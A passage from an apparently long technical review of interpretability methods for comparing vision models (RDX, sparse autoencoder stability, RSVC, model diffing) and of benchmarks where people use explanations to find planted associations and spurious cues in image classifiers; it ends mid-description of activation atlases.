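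No grid in that direction showed 8s, which suggests that the checkpoints differ less on 8s. Kondapaneni and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier on each checkpoint's representation. The two classifiers agreed on 98% of the 8s, compared with 95% of the 3s and 95% of the 5s. This is useful support for the grids because the classifiers' predictions were not used to choose them.

On the birds, the grids for the representation without "spotted wing" mixed spotted and unspotted wings, while the grids for the complete representation showed mostly birds with spotted wings. The effect of removing "yellow back" was less obvious. The incomplete representation's grids mixed birds with yellow heads and black backs and birds with black heads and yellow backs, but at first glance they seemed to group colourful birds better than the complete representation's grids did. Someone who didn't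 know which property was missing could easily have overlooked the mixing and concluded that the incomplete representation was the better one.

Further tests used digit networks trained with altered labels. In one pair, the first network had learned to give upside-down digits the same labels as upright ones, while the second had learned separate labels for them. RDX showed that the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s, and that the second kept such groups apart. In three other similar comparisons, at most two of the six grids from K-means or NMF were related to the known difference.

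These successes depend on the researchers' judgement of which grids were related to the difference, and the researchers already knew the answer. The differences were also larger and cleaner than one would usually expect between two real models.

### DINO against DINOv2

Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared models whose differences nobody had planned. They first compared the vision model DINO with its successor, DINOv2, on small groups of easily confused ImageNet categories.

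Two models can contain the same information in a different arrangement, so each RDX comparison was run with and without an alignment step. The alignment step learns a matrix M that transforms one model's activations, A, so as to maximise the CKA similarity between AM and the other model's activations, B. RDX then compares the aligned activations. The remaining differences are less likely to come from arrangement, although several equally good alignments may exist and lead to different grids.

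One of the groups contained gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. After alignment, DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on their faces, while DINO mixed them. DINO's distinctive groups were related more to the setting: siamangs on grass, distant primates among branches, primates behind fences, and poor-quality images such as those taken through glass. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 depends less on the background and would be better at distinguishing similar primates.

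Their own classifiers give this little support. A simple classifier identified 91.8% of the primates correctly when trained on DINO's representation and 92.1% when trained on DINOv2's. This doesn't refute the suggestion, because both kinds of gibbon belong to the same ImageNet category and the classifiers never had to separate them. But two models may group images in visibly different ways and still do almost equally well on a given task. The gap was larger on a group containing mittens, socks and Christmas stockings, at 93.3% for DINO and 96.5% for DINOv2.

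### CLIP before and after training on species

The other comparison was between CLIP and CLIP-iNat, a version of CLIP trained further on wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist. The table shows the results for four species of maple. RDX made five grids of nine images in each direction without using the species labels. Each number is how many of the nine images belonged to the grid's most common species.

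| Images that only this model groups closely | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 | Grid 4 | Grid 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| CLIP-iNat | 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

In CLIP-iNat's grids, 43 of the 45 images belonged to the most common species, compared with 25 of 45 in CLIP's. This difference is expected after training on labelled species. It is probably the best evidence that RDX can find a real difference between large models, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the images.

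Kondapaneni and colleagues also found that CLIP-iNat had one group for red maples in autumn colours and another for silver maples with both autumn and green leaves. CLIP grouped these images less tightly, so the researchers hypothesised that it organises maple leaves by colour or season more than by species.

Classifiers trained on either model did reasonably well on the red and silver maple grids, so Kondapaneni and colleagues accept that this difference may not matter for identifying species. On other grids, the CLIP-iNat classifier did better. In a grid of nine sugar maples, it classified seven correctly and the CLIP classifier five. In a grid of bushy young maples near rocks and water, it classified eight correctly and the CLIP classifier four. Nine images are too few to establish much, particularly when they were selected for being unusual. Over the whole set of maples, accuracy was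 79.6% for CLIP-iNat and 75.2% for CLIP.

Before alignment, RDX found a group of maples in autumn foliage that CLIP kept together and CLIP-iNat did not. The group disappeared after alignment, which suggests that CLIP-iNat contained the information but gave it less weight. This difference would change the results of a search for similar photographs by distance, but it matters much less for a new classifier trained on the activations, because the classifier can give the information more weight.

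For crows and ravens, further training changed CLIP's representation but did not improve it for classification (79.0% before and 78.7% after). RDX still found groups distinctive to each model, such as birds' footprints for CLIP and crows in urban settings for CLIP-iNat.

### A score that shares the method's distances

Kondapaneni and colleagues compare RDX with the older methods using the binary success rate (BSR), which is the fraction of image pairs in a grid made for model A whose rank distance is smaller in A than in B. A grid of nine images contains 36 pairs, and a BSR of 1 means that all of them are closer in A. RDX had a higher BSR than every older method in all groups of experiments.

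It is unsurprising that RDX scores higher on the BSR than the older methods, because it picks images by the same rank distances that the BSR checks, while they choose images for one model without considering the other. The researchers also set γ by trying several values on one comparison from each group of experiments and keeping the value with the highest BSR. The score therefore confirms that RDX works as designed, but it can't show that the resulting grids explain the difference between the models.

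In one additional check, they scored the grids again using ordinary distances, divided by the largest distance in each model, instead of ranks. RDX and its variants still generally did better than the older methods, so their advantage doesn't come only from using ranks twice. However, both scores measure only distance.

The BSR also does not measure the size of a difference. A pair with rank 500 in A and 501 in B counts as a success, just like a pair with ranks 1 and 1,000. Yet the locally biased difference exists because changes between distant images hardly matter.

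Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that the BSR can diverge from what people find informative. They compared a normal digit network with one that had learned to label 5s as 3s, using two versions of RDX that could reach the same BSR. In one direction of the comparison, the version with rank distances gave three clean grids of 3s, the expected difference. The version with ordinary distances gave one grid of 3s and two unrelated to that difference. The researchers advise against optimising for the BSR directly and recommend always checking the grids by eye.

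### What people can learn from the grids

The result of checking by eye may depend on who is looking. The May 2025 preprint of *Representational Difference Explanations* contains no user study, and the abstract that Kondapaneni and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 doesn't mention one. The project page invites readers to guess which digit checkpoint each set of grids came from, but it gives no participants or scores.

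There are signs that viewers would disagree about what a grid shows. The paper describes one of DINOv2's primate grids as gibbons swinging in trees and, elsewhere, as orangutans and gibbons playing, though orangutans weren't one of the chosen categories. The researchers also had ChatGPT-4o describe the crow and raven grids. They described one of CLIP-iNat's grids as perched crows in urban settings, while ChatGPT-4o described it as birds flying in the sky. They described the next grid as flying crows, and ChatGPT-4o described it as birds with other wildlife, such as a bear or an eagle. RDX may have found real differences in all these cases, but a viewer still has to work out what the nine images have in common.

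A version of the two-image prediction test could measure how well people do this. Participants would see the grids for both models, then a new pair of images, and predict which model places the pair closer together. Drawing the new pairs from the whole dataset would also test whether the grids give any information about images that RDX didn't select.

This matters because RDX shows only a tiny part of the data. With five grids of nine images, a viewer comparing the bird representations in one direction sees 45 of about 5,000 photographs, or 0.9%. These photographs also come from the extreme end of a ranking, although RDX ranks by disagreement between the models instead of by activation. Kondapaneni and colleagues define a concept as the grid itself, so by their definition the grid leaves nothing out. But each grid comes from a larger cluster, and a viewer who takes it to represent the whole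 cluster makes the same kind of inference that failed with NMF.

The definition also excludes properties that vary by degree. Suppose a dataset contains shapes that change gradually from squares to circles, and a concept responds more strongly to rounder shapes. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that RDX could show several groups of shapes but couldn't show that they lie along a continuous scale.

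RDX must also store a distance for every pair of images. RDX took about 33 seconds on the bird photographs, and the researchers haven't tried it on more than about 5,000 images. For all of ImageNet's training images, it would need about 1.6 trillion distances per model. In practice, someone has to choose a small set of images first, such as three kinds of primate. Two models could represent everything in that set the same way and still represent birds differently, so finding no differences would be weak evidence for universality.

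## Can the images make similar models look different?

Two models can produce different pictures even though they respond to ordinary images in almost the same way. The difference may come from the search that produces a feature visualisation, or from the method that extracted the concepts. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell whether they reflect a real difference between the models.

### Different pictures from units that agree

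Two units can respond similarly to photographs but have very different feature visualisations. Suppose a unit in one network has the activation x₁ + x₂ and a unit in another has 6x₁ − 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are neighbouring pixels. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If both are 0.5, both units have an activation of 1.0. If x₁ is 0.51 and x₂ is 0.49, the activations are 1.0 and 1.1. But feature visualisation searches for the image that activates a unit most. Among images of length 1, that is about (0.71, 0.71) for the first unit, a plain bright patch, and (0.83, −0.55) for the second, a sharp edge.

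A strong smoothness penalty would give both units the same plain patch. But a researcher who developed the method on the first network would have no reason to add the penalty, because the first unit's picture is the same without it. The same settings would then produce images that look fine on the first network and harsh patterns on the second.

A similar problem may affect real comparisons, because researchers tuned the standard method mostly on InceptionV1. Other architectures have different strides and pooling layers, which leave different patterns in the gradient. In tests by Görgün and colleagues, the Fourier-based search produced pictures of the intended category far more often on ConvNeXt than on DenseNet. A poor picture from DenseNet is therefore weak evidence that DenseNet represents the category poorly. A comparison needs settings chosen separately for each network, and several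 pictures from each, because restarting the search changes a picture's layout.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small deliberate changes to its input, also affects how visualisations look. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the first unit's activation by 0.02 and the second's by 0.10, so this training would favour the first kind of unit. The cleaner pictures then reflect a real difference in sensitivity to small changes, but they don't show that only the robust network has learned to detect fur or wheels. In the prediction tests, a robust ResNet-50 stood out when people used its synthetic images but not when they used photographs.

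### Two dictionaries from one model

Image grids avoid the search but usually depend on a dictionary of concepts, and researchers often train a separate one for each model. A concept in one dictionary may have no counterpart in the other. That doesn't mean the concept is unique to its model, because two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model can differ just as visibly.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by repeating the training four times on the same data with different random seeds. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices. They paired the directions in two dictionaries so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible:

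stability = max over pairings of (1/m) Σ cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)

Here d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ and m is the number of concepts. Identical dictionaries score 1. The table gives this score and the reconstruction accuracy (R²) for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts.

| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the total size of the weights | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE (only k concepts active at once) | 0.90 | 0.54 |
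| Convex NMF, an older form of dictionary learning | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.89 | 0.93 |

In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no real counterpart in another run (cosine 0.58). Fel and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts survive a rerun and the rest are new. The average alone can't establish this, since it would be the same if every concept had changed partially. Either way, someone who counted unmatched concepts as unique would find many of them even when comparing DINOv2 with itself.

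Another of their experiments shows how easily an SAE can miss something that the model represents. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, and trained each SAE to find exactly as many concepts as there were kinds of object. They then checked how accurately the best concept for each kind of object indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs averaged 81% and archetypal SAEs 95%. The sets contained 9 to 20 kinds of object, so a concept that never activated would be right 56% to 80% of the time if all kinds were equally common. Both SAEs received activations from the same model, so the TopK SAEs missed information that the activations contained.

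### Does the archetypal method fix it?

An archetypal SAE requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Fel and colleagues first summarise the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C, and then learn the dictionary

D = WC + Λ

where each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The relaxed version allows a small correction, Λ.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the reported stability comes from how the dictionaries are initialised. The procedure computes the cluster centres once and uses them as the initial directions in every run, so all runs begin with identical dictionaries, while ordinary SAEs begin with random ones. To isolate the effect of this fixed start, they gave the same one to an ordinary TopK SAE. Distance here is 1 minus the average cosine between partners.

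| SAE trained on DINOv2 | Distance between two runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

When runs shared a starting point, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs from random starting points on a language model. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, whereas the distance for ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. In that test, the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

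Their vision experiment used only photographs of rabbits, and they didn't try other settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere. Their objection about what the original comparison can show is still convincing. The main problem remains, however, because a distance of 0.433 for TopK SAEs with random starts corresponds to a stability of 0.567, close to what Fel and colleagues found.

A shared start also does little to help compare different models, because a direction in one model's activation space has no fixed meaning in another's. Even within one model, cosines can exaggerate agreement. If all the activations share a large average, every vector points partly the same way. For DINOv2, the average cosine between cluster centres fell from 0.298 to about zero once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation.

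### Matching units by their activations

Researchers can avoid comparing directions by running both models on the same images and comparing the activations. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) does this for individual units in several vision models, using 1,600 images from a generator network that is itself one of the models compared. It measures the distance between the activation maps of each unit in the generator and each unit in another model, and keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five nearest. The result is a list of matching units, one from each model, for things such as edges or faces.

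This procedure doesn't test whether a difference is real. A unit without a match might respond to something that the other model represents across several units. The matches also need a control, because the closest pair of units in any two networks always counts as a match, however weak the resemblance.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) used untrained networks as a control in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared vision models of up to 5 billion parameters with image generators of similar size, using 50,000 generated pictures. They counted two neurons as a match only if each one's activations correlated more strongly with the other's than with those of any other neuron in the opposite model. Untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size.

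In trained models, the number of matches grew roughly as cxᵅ, where x is the number of neurons, c is a constant and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60%. Pairs of large models therefore look less alike when compared neuron by neuron. Dravid and colleagues propose that each network mixes its less important features across neurons differently. If so, two large models could represent the same features even though most of their neurons have no match. DINOv3, however, showed no steady trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the extra constraints in its training changed how its neurons organise features.

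### A language model as judge of the grids

Dravid and colleagues also tested whether matched neurons are easier to interpret. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 top-activating images for a neuron, with maps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether one coherent visual feature explained them all. For each model, GPT-5.4 judged five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 unmatched ones. In larger OpenCLIP models, more of the matched neurons and fewer of the unmatched ones appeared to have a single meaning. DINOv2 and the generators showed the same pattern.

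To check the judge, GPT-5.4, the researchers gave it ten new images for each of 500 random neurons. Five were the next highest in the ranking and five were drawn at random from the lower half. It classified 79% correctly, against 50% by chance, although it missed about 30% of the activating images. This shows that it had usually learned something useful from the grid, but it doesn't validate the verdict that a neuron has only one meaning. For the invented unit that responds to cats and cars, both the grid and the five new activating images would show only cats.

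GPT-5.4 also judged fewer neurons coherent when it saw more images, though the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same. The judgements can therefore support the claim that matched neurons have more consistent top images than unmatched ones, and that this gap widens with size. They can't establish the true proportion of neurons with one meaning. They also can't show that two models agree, because GPT-5.4 judged each neuron on its own.

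### Predicting one model's concepts from another

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, deal more directly with concepts that one dictionary has missed. Their method, RSVC, which came before RDX, takes two models and a set of images that either model assigns to a given category. It cuts each image into 16 patches and extracts ten concepts from each model, using NMF or a variant of it.

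Matching the two lists of concepts would be risky. One list might combine a dog's ears and snout in a single concept while the other separates them, although both models represent both parts. RSVC instead tries to predict each concept in one model from all the activations in the other. Let uᵢ be the concept's weight for patch i in the first model, and aᵢ the second model's activations for that patch. The method finds the list of numbers w that minimises

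(1/n) Σ (aᵢ·w − uᵢ)² + λ‖w‖₁

where n is the number of patches and ‖w‖₁ is the total size of the entries in w, so a larger λ forces the prediction to use fewer neurons. The output is the correlation between predicted and actual weights on new images. A high score means the second model contains the information, even if its own dictionary has no such concept.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this on two networks with a known difference. Both were trained on bird photographs, some with a small pink square. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped with classification. For the other, it appeared on half the images of every species, so it didn't help. The second network's activations predicted the first network's pink-square concept with a correlation of about 0, but they predicted two other eider concepts well, one for the bird's black and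 white pattern and one for water.

A low correlation might still concern images that hardly matter to the model's decisions. The replacement test checks this as follows:

1. Take the first model's concept weights for an image and replace one of them with the prediction from the second model.
2. Rebuild the activations from the weights and run the rest of the first model.
3. Repeat the calculation with a prediction from the first model's own activations, which gives a baseline for ordinary prediction error.
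4. Compare the two sets of activations, output scores and predicted categories.

When a concept had little influence on the first model's decisions, replacing it with even a poor prediction left the output scores almost unchanged. Worse predictions of influential concepts generally changed the output more. A difference that passes this test is real in the sense that the second model's version of the concept would not have the same effect on the first model's output.

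A poor prediction may still share its top-activating images with the real concept, because the formula penalises large errors most and these can most easily occur where the weights are largest. RSVC therefore also shows patches for which the prediction is much too high or too low. In one case, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting barbells. The prediction from a small ViT was too high for weight plates and too low for people near gym equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the ViT doesn't represent hands lifting weights. But the ViT may instead represent them in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

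Increasing λ lowers the similarity scores, and going from 10 to 20 concepts disproportionately increases the number of dissimilar ones. A count of "unique" concepts therefore partly reflects the researcher's choice of settings.

### One dictionary for several models

Another way to avoid mismatched dictionaries is to learn a single one. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the activations of several vision models and converts them into one shared list of concept weights, Z. A separate decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's activations:

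Âⱼ = ZDⱼ

Row i of Dⱼ is concept i's direction in model j, so each concept has a direction in every model and doesn't need to be matched across models afterwards. To test whether a concept belongs to only one model, a researcher could remove it and see which models' reconstructions get worse. However, training favours concepts that help to reconstruct several models at once, so the dictionary might miss a rare concept found in only one.

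The crosscoder, a related tool for language models, also learns one dictionary for two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that published uses have mostly compared a model with a further-trained version of itself, though the method could in theory compare any two models.

### Following a concept through further training

Comparing a model before and after further training is often called model diffing. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models adapted to accept images. They start with an SAE trained on the original language model and continue training it on the adapted model's activations. Because the second dictionary starts from the first, concept 500 in one should correspond to concept 500 in the other. The researchers also checked this by matching the full dictionaries.

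The output lists concepts that are active when the model processes images and whose directions have rotated the most, meaning they are among the 25% of concepts with the lowest cosine between old and new directions. A quarter of the concepts would therefore count as rotated even if the adaptation had changed nothing. Continuing to train the SAE on the original language model would show how much rotation to expect from training alone.

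Batra and colleagues then test whether the adapted model uses a concept. If y is a list of activations and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace y with

y − (y·v)v

at every layer, which removes the part of y that lies along v. Removing one concept linked to "above" lowered accuracy on a set of spatial questions by 15.5 percentage points, but lowered it by only 0.1 points on general questions about images and 0.9 on relations such as "wears" or "holds".

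Batra and colleagues ranked the concepts by the size of this drop and tested each on a subset built from the examples that activated it most, so the largest drops probably overstate the typical effect. The narrow damage is still good evidence that the adapted model uses these directions for spatial questions. It doesn't prove that the adaptation created them, since the original language model may have used the same directions for spatial words.

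### Two training runs of the same model

All these comparisons need a baseline for how different two models look when they don't differ in any important way. Suppose 30% of the concepts in model A have no match in model B. If 28% also have no match in a second training run of A, there is little to explain. If only 5% lack a match in that second run, the difference between A and B is worth investigating.

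Kondapaneni and colleagues ran this control for two ViTs with different initial training, DINO and MAE (a model trained to fill in hidden parts of images). They trained each further on bird photographs with two seeds. Average concept similarity was 0.80 between DINO and MAE for both seeds, and 0.89 between the two DINO runs. The two DINO runs therefore differed by 0.11, more than half of the apparent gap of 0.20 between DINO and MAE.

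Even this control is too lenient, because both DINO runs started from the same pretrained weights. Training DINO twice from scratch might have given a lower similarity. Two SAEs that start with the same directions have the same problem. For an independent rerun, researchers should change both the random starting weights and the order of the training data, for the dictionary as well as the model.

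Kondapaneni and colleagues also trained small ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch. Two networks that differed only in their random seed learned very similar concepts. Leaving out 169 categories of waterbird made the concepts slightly less similar, and adding photographs of cars made them much less similar. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet had the largest effect. This ordering suggests that the method measures real changes in training, not just noise.

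The choice of images also affects which neurons match. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between OpenCLIP and DINOv2 twice, once with real photographs and once with generated pictures. About 20% of all the pairs found appeared in only one of the two sets of matches. Both models in a comparison should therefore process the same images.

Few researchers can afford to train a large model twice. Learning two dictionaries for the same trained model is cheaper, but it is only a partial control because it measures how much the analysis varies, not how much training does.

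Averages can't show whether a particular concept is unique to one model. Kondapaneni and colleagues found a concept for blue jays' tails in DINO that they could not predict well from MAE, but they also found that individual concepts change with the random seed. Before attributing the tail concept to DINO's training, a researcher should check that it appears in a second DINO run but not in a second MAE run.

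## Do these explanations help people find faults in a model?

A picture can draw attention to a fault even if it leaves out much of what a unit encodes. For example, if a picture meant to explain the category "hummingbird" shows a bird feeder, a researcher has a reason to check how the model treats feeders. To measure how often pictures reveal faults, researchers need either a model whose faults they already know or a way to confirm a suspected fault without the pictures.

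### Twelve planted associations

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve false associations in a ResNet-50. Each linked a cue to an unrelated ImageNet category. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the network classify the photograph as "cicada". The table shows how often the cues produced the wrong category.

| Kind of cue | Examples | Success rate |
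|---|---|---|
| Small patch added to the image | Smiley face, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Jaguar fur, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object in the photograph | Fork, doughnut | 31–43% |

The study compared nine methods of making pictures, four of them versions of feature visualisation. For each association, the researchers made 100 pictures with each method and kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective. A separate group of 100 people for each method looked at the ten pictures for an association and chose the cue from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

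With the best single method, people chose the right answer 49% of the time, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the web page of a later competition. If everyone who failed to recognise a cue guessed evenly among the options, people recognised only about 42% of the cues. Another group, who saw the pictures from all nine methods, did best overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

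The usefulness of feature visualisation depended on how the search represented the image. Pictures of the affected category's output unit were among the least helpful explanations with Fourier parameterisation, but among the most helpful with a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Both methods were applied to the same ResNet-50, so the difference came from how the images were made.

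Pictures of units inside the network helped less than pictures of the output unit. For the internal units, Casper and colleagues chose the ten in the second-to-last layer that most raised the affected category's score. They suggest that the network detects a cue through several units together, and that many of the chosen units also responded to unrelated things.

The other successful methods searched for a patch that would change the network's label for other photographs when pasted into them. This suits the task better because the image with the highest cicada score will probably show a cicada, whereas a patch that makes the network label other photographs as cicadas could equally show a fork.

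No method helped people find the styles. The associations can't have been too weak, since the styles changed the network's answer far more often than the objects did. Even when given images that already contained a patch, most of the 16 heatmap methods tested struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

Networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly, so Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be much harder to find. They also caution that failure on twelve multiple-choice questions doesn't prove that a method is useless. Every question had a right answer, and nobody judged pictures from a network with no planted association, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often people would see a fault that isn't there.

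### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on four entries that tried to beat the 49%. Yun's team succeeded with a generator that makes patches to paste into photographs. They penalised patches that resembled the affected category, so that the search wouldn't simply produce a picture of a cicada. Moore and colleagues, who came second, used a similar penalty.

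The entry closest to ordinary feature visualisation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, came fourth. They found that when they maximised the category's score, the stronger features of the real object tended to obscure subtle ones, such as the planted cues. Changing the objective did not eliminate this tendency. The problem comes from relying on a unit's strongest input, because a cue can change the network's answer without being what activates the output unit most.

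Entrants also tried to name four secret cues, this time without a list of options. Five entries took part.

| Secret cue | Affected category | Entries that named it | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 5 | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 3 | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 4 | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 3 | Christmas tree, boxing gloves |

The answer "boxing gloves" may have been partly right, because gloves often appear with punching bags and the network could have learned that association from ordinary photographs. The competition counted only the planted cue as correct, but a developer looking for real faults would want to check the gloves too.

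Two entries, one by Yun's team and one by Nicolson, named all four cues. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, produces words instead of pictures. It estimates how sensitive the network is to a concept such as "carrot" and identifies concepts that matter more to the altered network than to an ordinary one. Yun's team also compared the altered network's predictions with those of an unaltered one. A developer whose model has picked up a fault in training usually has no clean copy to compare it with, so these two results probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

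The competition report concludes that people can now find patches and objects with the right tools, while styles remain elusive.

### Cues that networks pick up by themselves

A spurious cue is something that often accompanies an object without being part of it. Networks trained on ordinary photographs learn many such cues, and nobody has a complete list. Researchers therefore ask people to look for possible spurious cues in pictures, then check them in a separate test.

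Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, had crowd workers judge what a model's units responded to in 232 ImageNet categories. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because pictures of its units are easier to read. For each category, they ranked the units in the second-to-last layer by importance, defined as a unit's average activation for the category multiplied by its weight in the category's score, and took the top five. Five crowd workers saw the five images from the category that activated each unit most, with heatmaps and versions altered to activate the unit more. The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

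The altered images were useful when a heatmap covered two things. In one example, the heatmap highlighted both a cougar and some wires, and raising the unit's activation exaggerated the wires.

Most workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units to be spurious, and these 160 came from 93 categories. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five units spurious. These proportions don't necessarily apply to the rest of ImageNet, because Singla and Feizi chose categories on which models were especially accurate or inaccurate.

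They then tested whether a standard ResNet-50 relied on the same cues by adding noise to the areas marked in the heatmaps. For the class "drake" (a male duck), accuracy was 95.4% on the original images. Noise on any of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, compared with at most 4.6 points for noise on parts of the bird, such as its head.

In 34 of the 93 categories, noise on at least one spurious area reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one part of the object. This criterion is lenient because it can compare the most harmful spurious area with the least harmful part of the object. Across all the categories, four standard models lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious areas as from noise on objects. The areas differ in size, so they receive different amounts of noise, but Singla and Feizi found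 similar trends in individual categories when they made the amounts similar.

The noise test shows that the model needs an area of the image, but not that the cue alone can produce the answer. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested the second claim with real photographs that showed the cue without the object.

They also examined directions instead of single units. For each category, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations for that category's training images vary most. The category's score for an image x is then

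score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

where each α is the contribution of one direction. For "hummingbird", one direction stood for bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the training images. When Neuhaus and colleagues examined single units with the earlier method, the top five for this category showed similar groups of images, and none revealed the feeder.

A labeller saw ten directions per category, each with the five images that activated it most, heatmaps and a synthetic picture optimised from plain grey. A direction counted as spurious only if all three pointed mainly to something other than the object. One person labelled all 1,000 categories in about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per category. After a second labeller checked the results, 322 spurious cues in 233 categories remained.

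Neuhaus and colleagues say the top-activating images are in principle enough to find a spurious cue. The synthetic picture helped them judge how harmful the cue was. If the picture showed a feeder but no bird, and the network still confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone might be enough to produce that label.

Tests on real photographs confirmed this. Four networks classified photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", even when bees were on the feeder and "bee" was an available category. The networks also mistook graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus plants for koalas. An ordinary test set would hardly reveal these faults, because photographs of feeders usually show hummingbirds too.

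### What happens when researchers remove the cue

For each of 100 of the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that showed the cue without the object. They then measured an AUC, the chance that a model assigns the category a higher probability for a test photograph of the object than for one of these 75 photographs. A model that ignores the cue should score close to 1.

They also proposed a repair called SpuFix, which subtracts a spurious direction's contribution from the category's score whenever that contribution is positive. For example, if a feeder adds 4 to the hummingbird score, SpuFix subtracts 4.

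| Model | AUC before | AUC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| EVA-G | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

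The first row probably exaggerates both the fault and the repair. The researchers found the photographs by ranking a large collection by the α values of the network in that row, then kept those that at least two of four networks had misclassified. SpuFix then removes the contributions that put the photographs at the top of the ranking. The other rows are better evidence that the cues matter beyond one network, but in those rows the repair helped only a little. The AUC also doesn't measure how often a feeder causes a mistake, because photographs that the four networks classified correctly rarely entered the test.

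NeuroInspect, the debugging method by Ju and colleagues, uses the model's mistakes to decide which units to picture. For each misclassified image, it searches for a small change to the second-to-last layer's activations that would correct the answer. The change lowers the activation of units that were too active and raises it for units that weren't active enough. The method then makes pictures only of the units that appear most often among each image's five largest changes. This saves the viewer from inspecting thousands of units, but a change that corrects a mistake doesn't necessarily reverse its cause. For example, raising a fur unit's activation might correct a mistake caused by the background.

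### DEXTER and known biases

In 2025, Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER, a method that searches for text prompts whose generated images strongly activate a classifier, on two datasets with well-known biases. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird.

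The researchers used CLIP to pick out photographs that matched the words DEXTER had found for each category. They then trained a new classifier to do well on its worst group, such as blond men. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7 | 94.9 | 62.6 | 97.3 |
| With groups from DEXTER's words | 91.3 | 91.7 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
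| With the correct group labels | 90.0 | 93.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 |

DEXTER's words were therefore about as useful as the correct labels. An older method that takes its words from captions of misclassified images did almost as well (90.4 and 90.7 for the worst groups). DEXTER's advantage is that it can find the words without training images, although the repair still needs them. Nobody had to notice a bias in a picture, so this experiment doesn't show that the pictures help people.

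In a second experiment, this time with human participants, Carnemolla and colleagues trained classifiers to tell people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. One classifier's training data overrepresented men in one age group and women in the other, while another's was balanced. A language model wrote a report on each classifier from captions of 50 generated images per age group. Participants rated the reports for the biased classifier 4.20 and 4.10 out of 5, and those for the balanced classifier 3.89 and 3.88.

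But the participants already knew the datasets' biases, so they could judge whether a report matched them, which is much easier than discovering a bias. In a better test, people would have to identify which of the two classifiers was biased without being told this information. Such a test would also measure false alarms, which the planted-association benchmark couldn't.

### The baseball and the shark

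*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) provides a good example of a picture that led to a test. An activation atlas is a map of what a layer represents, and the researchers made theirs for InceptionV1 as follows:

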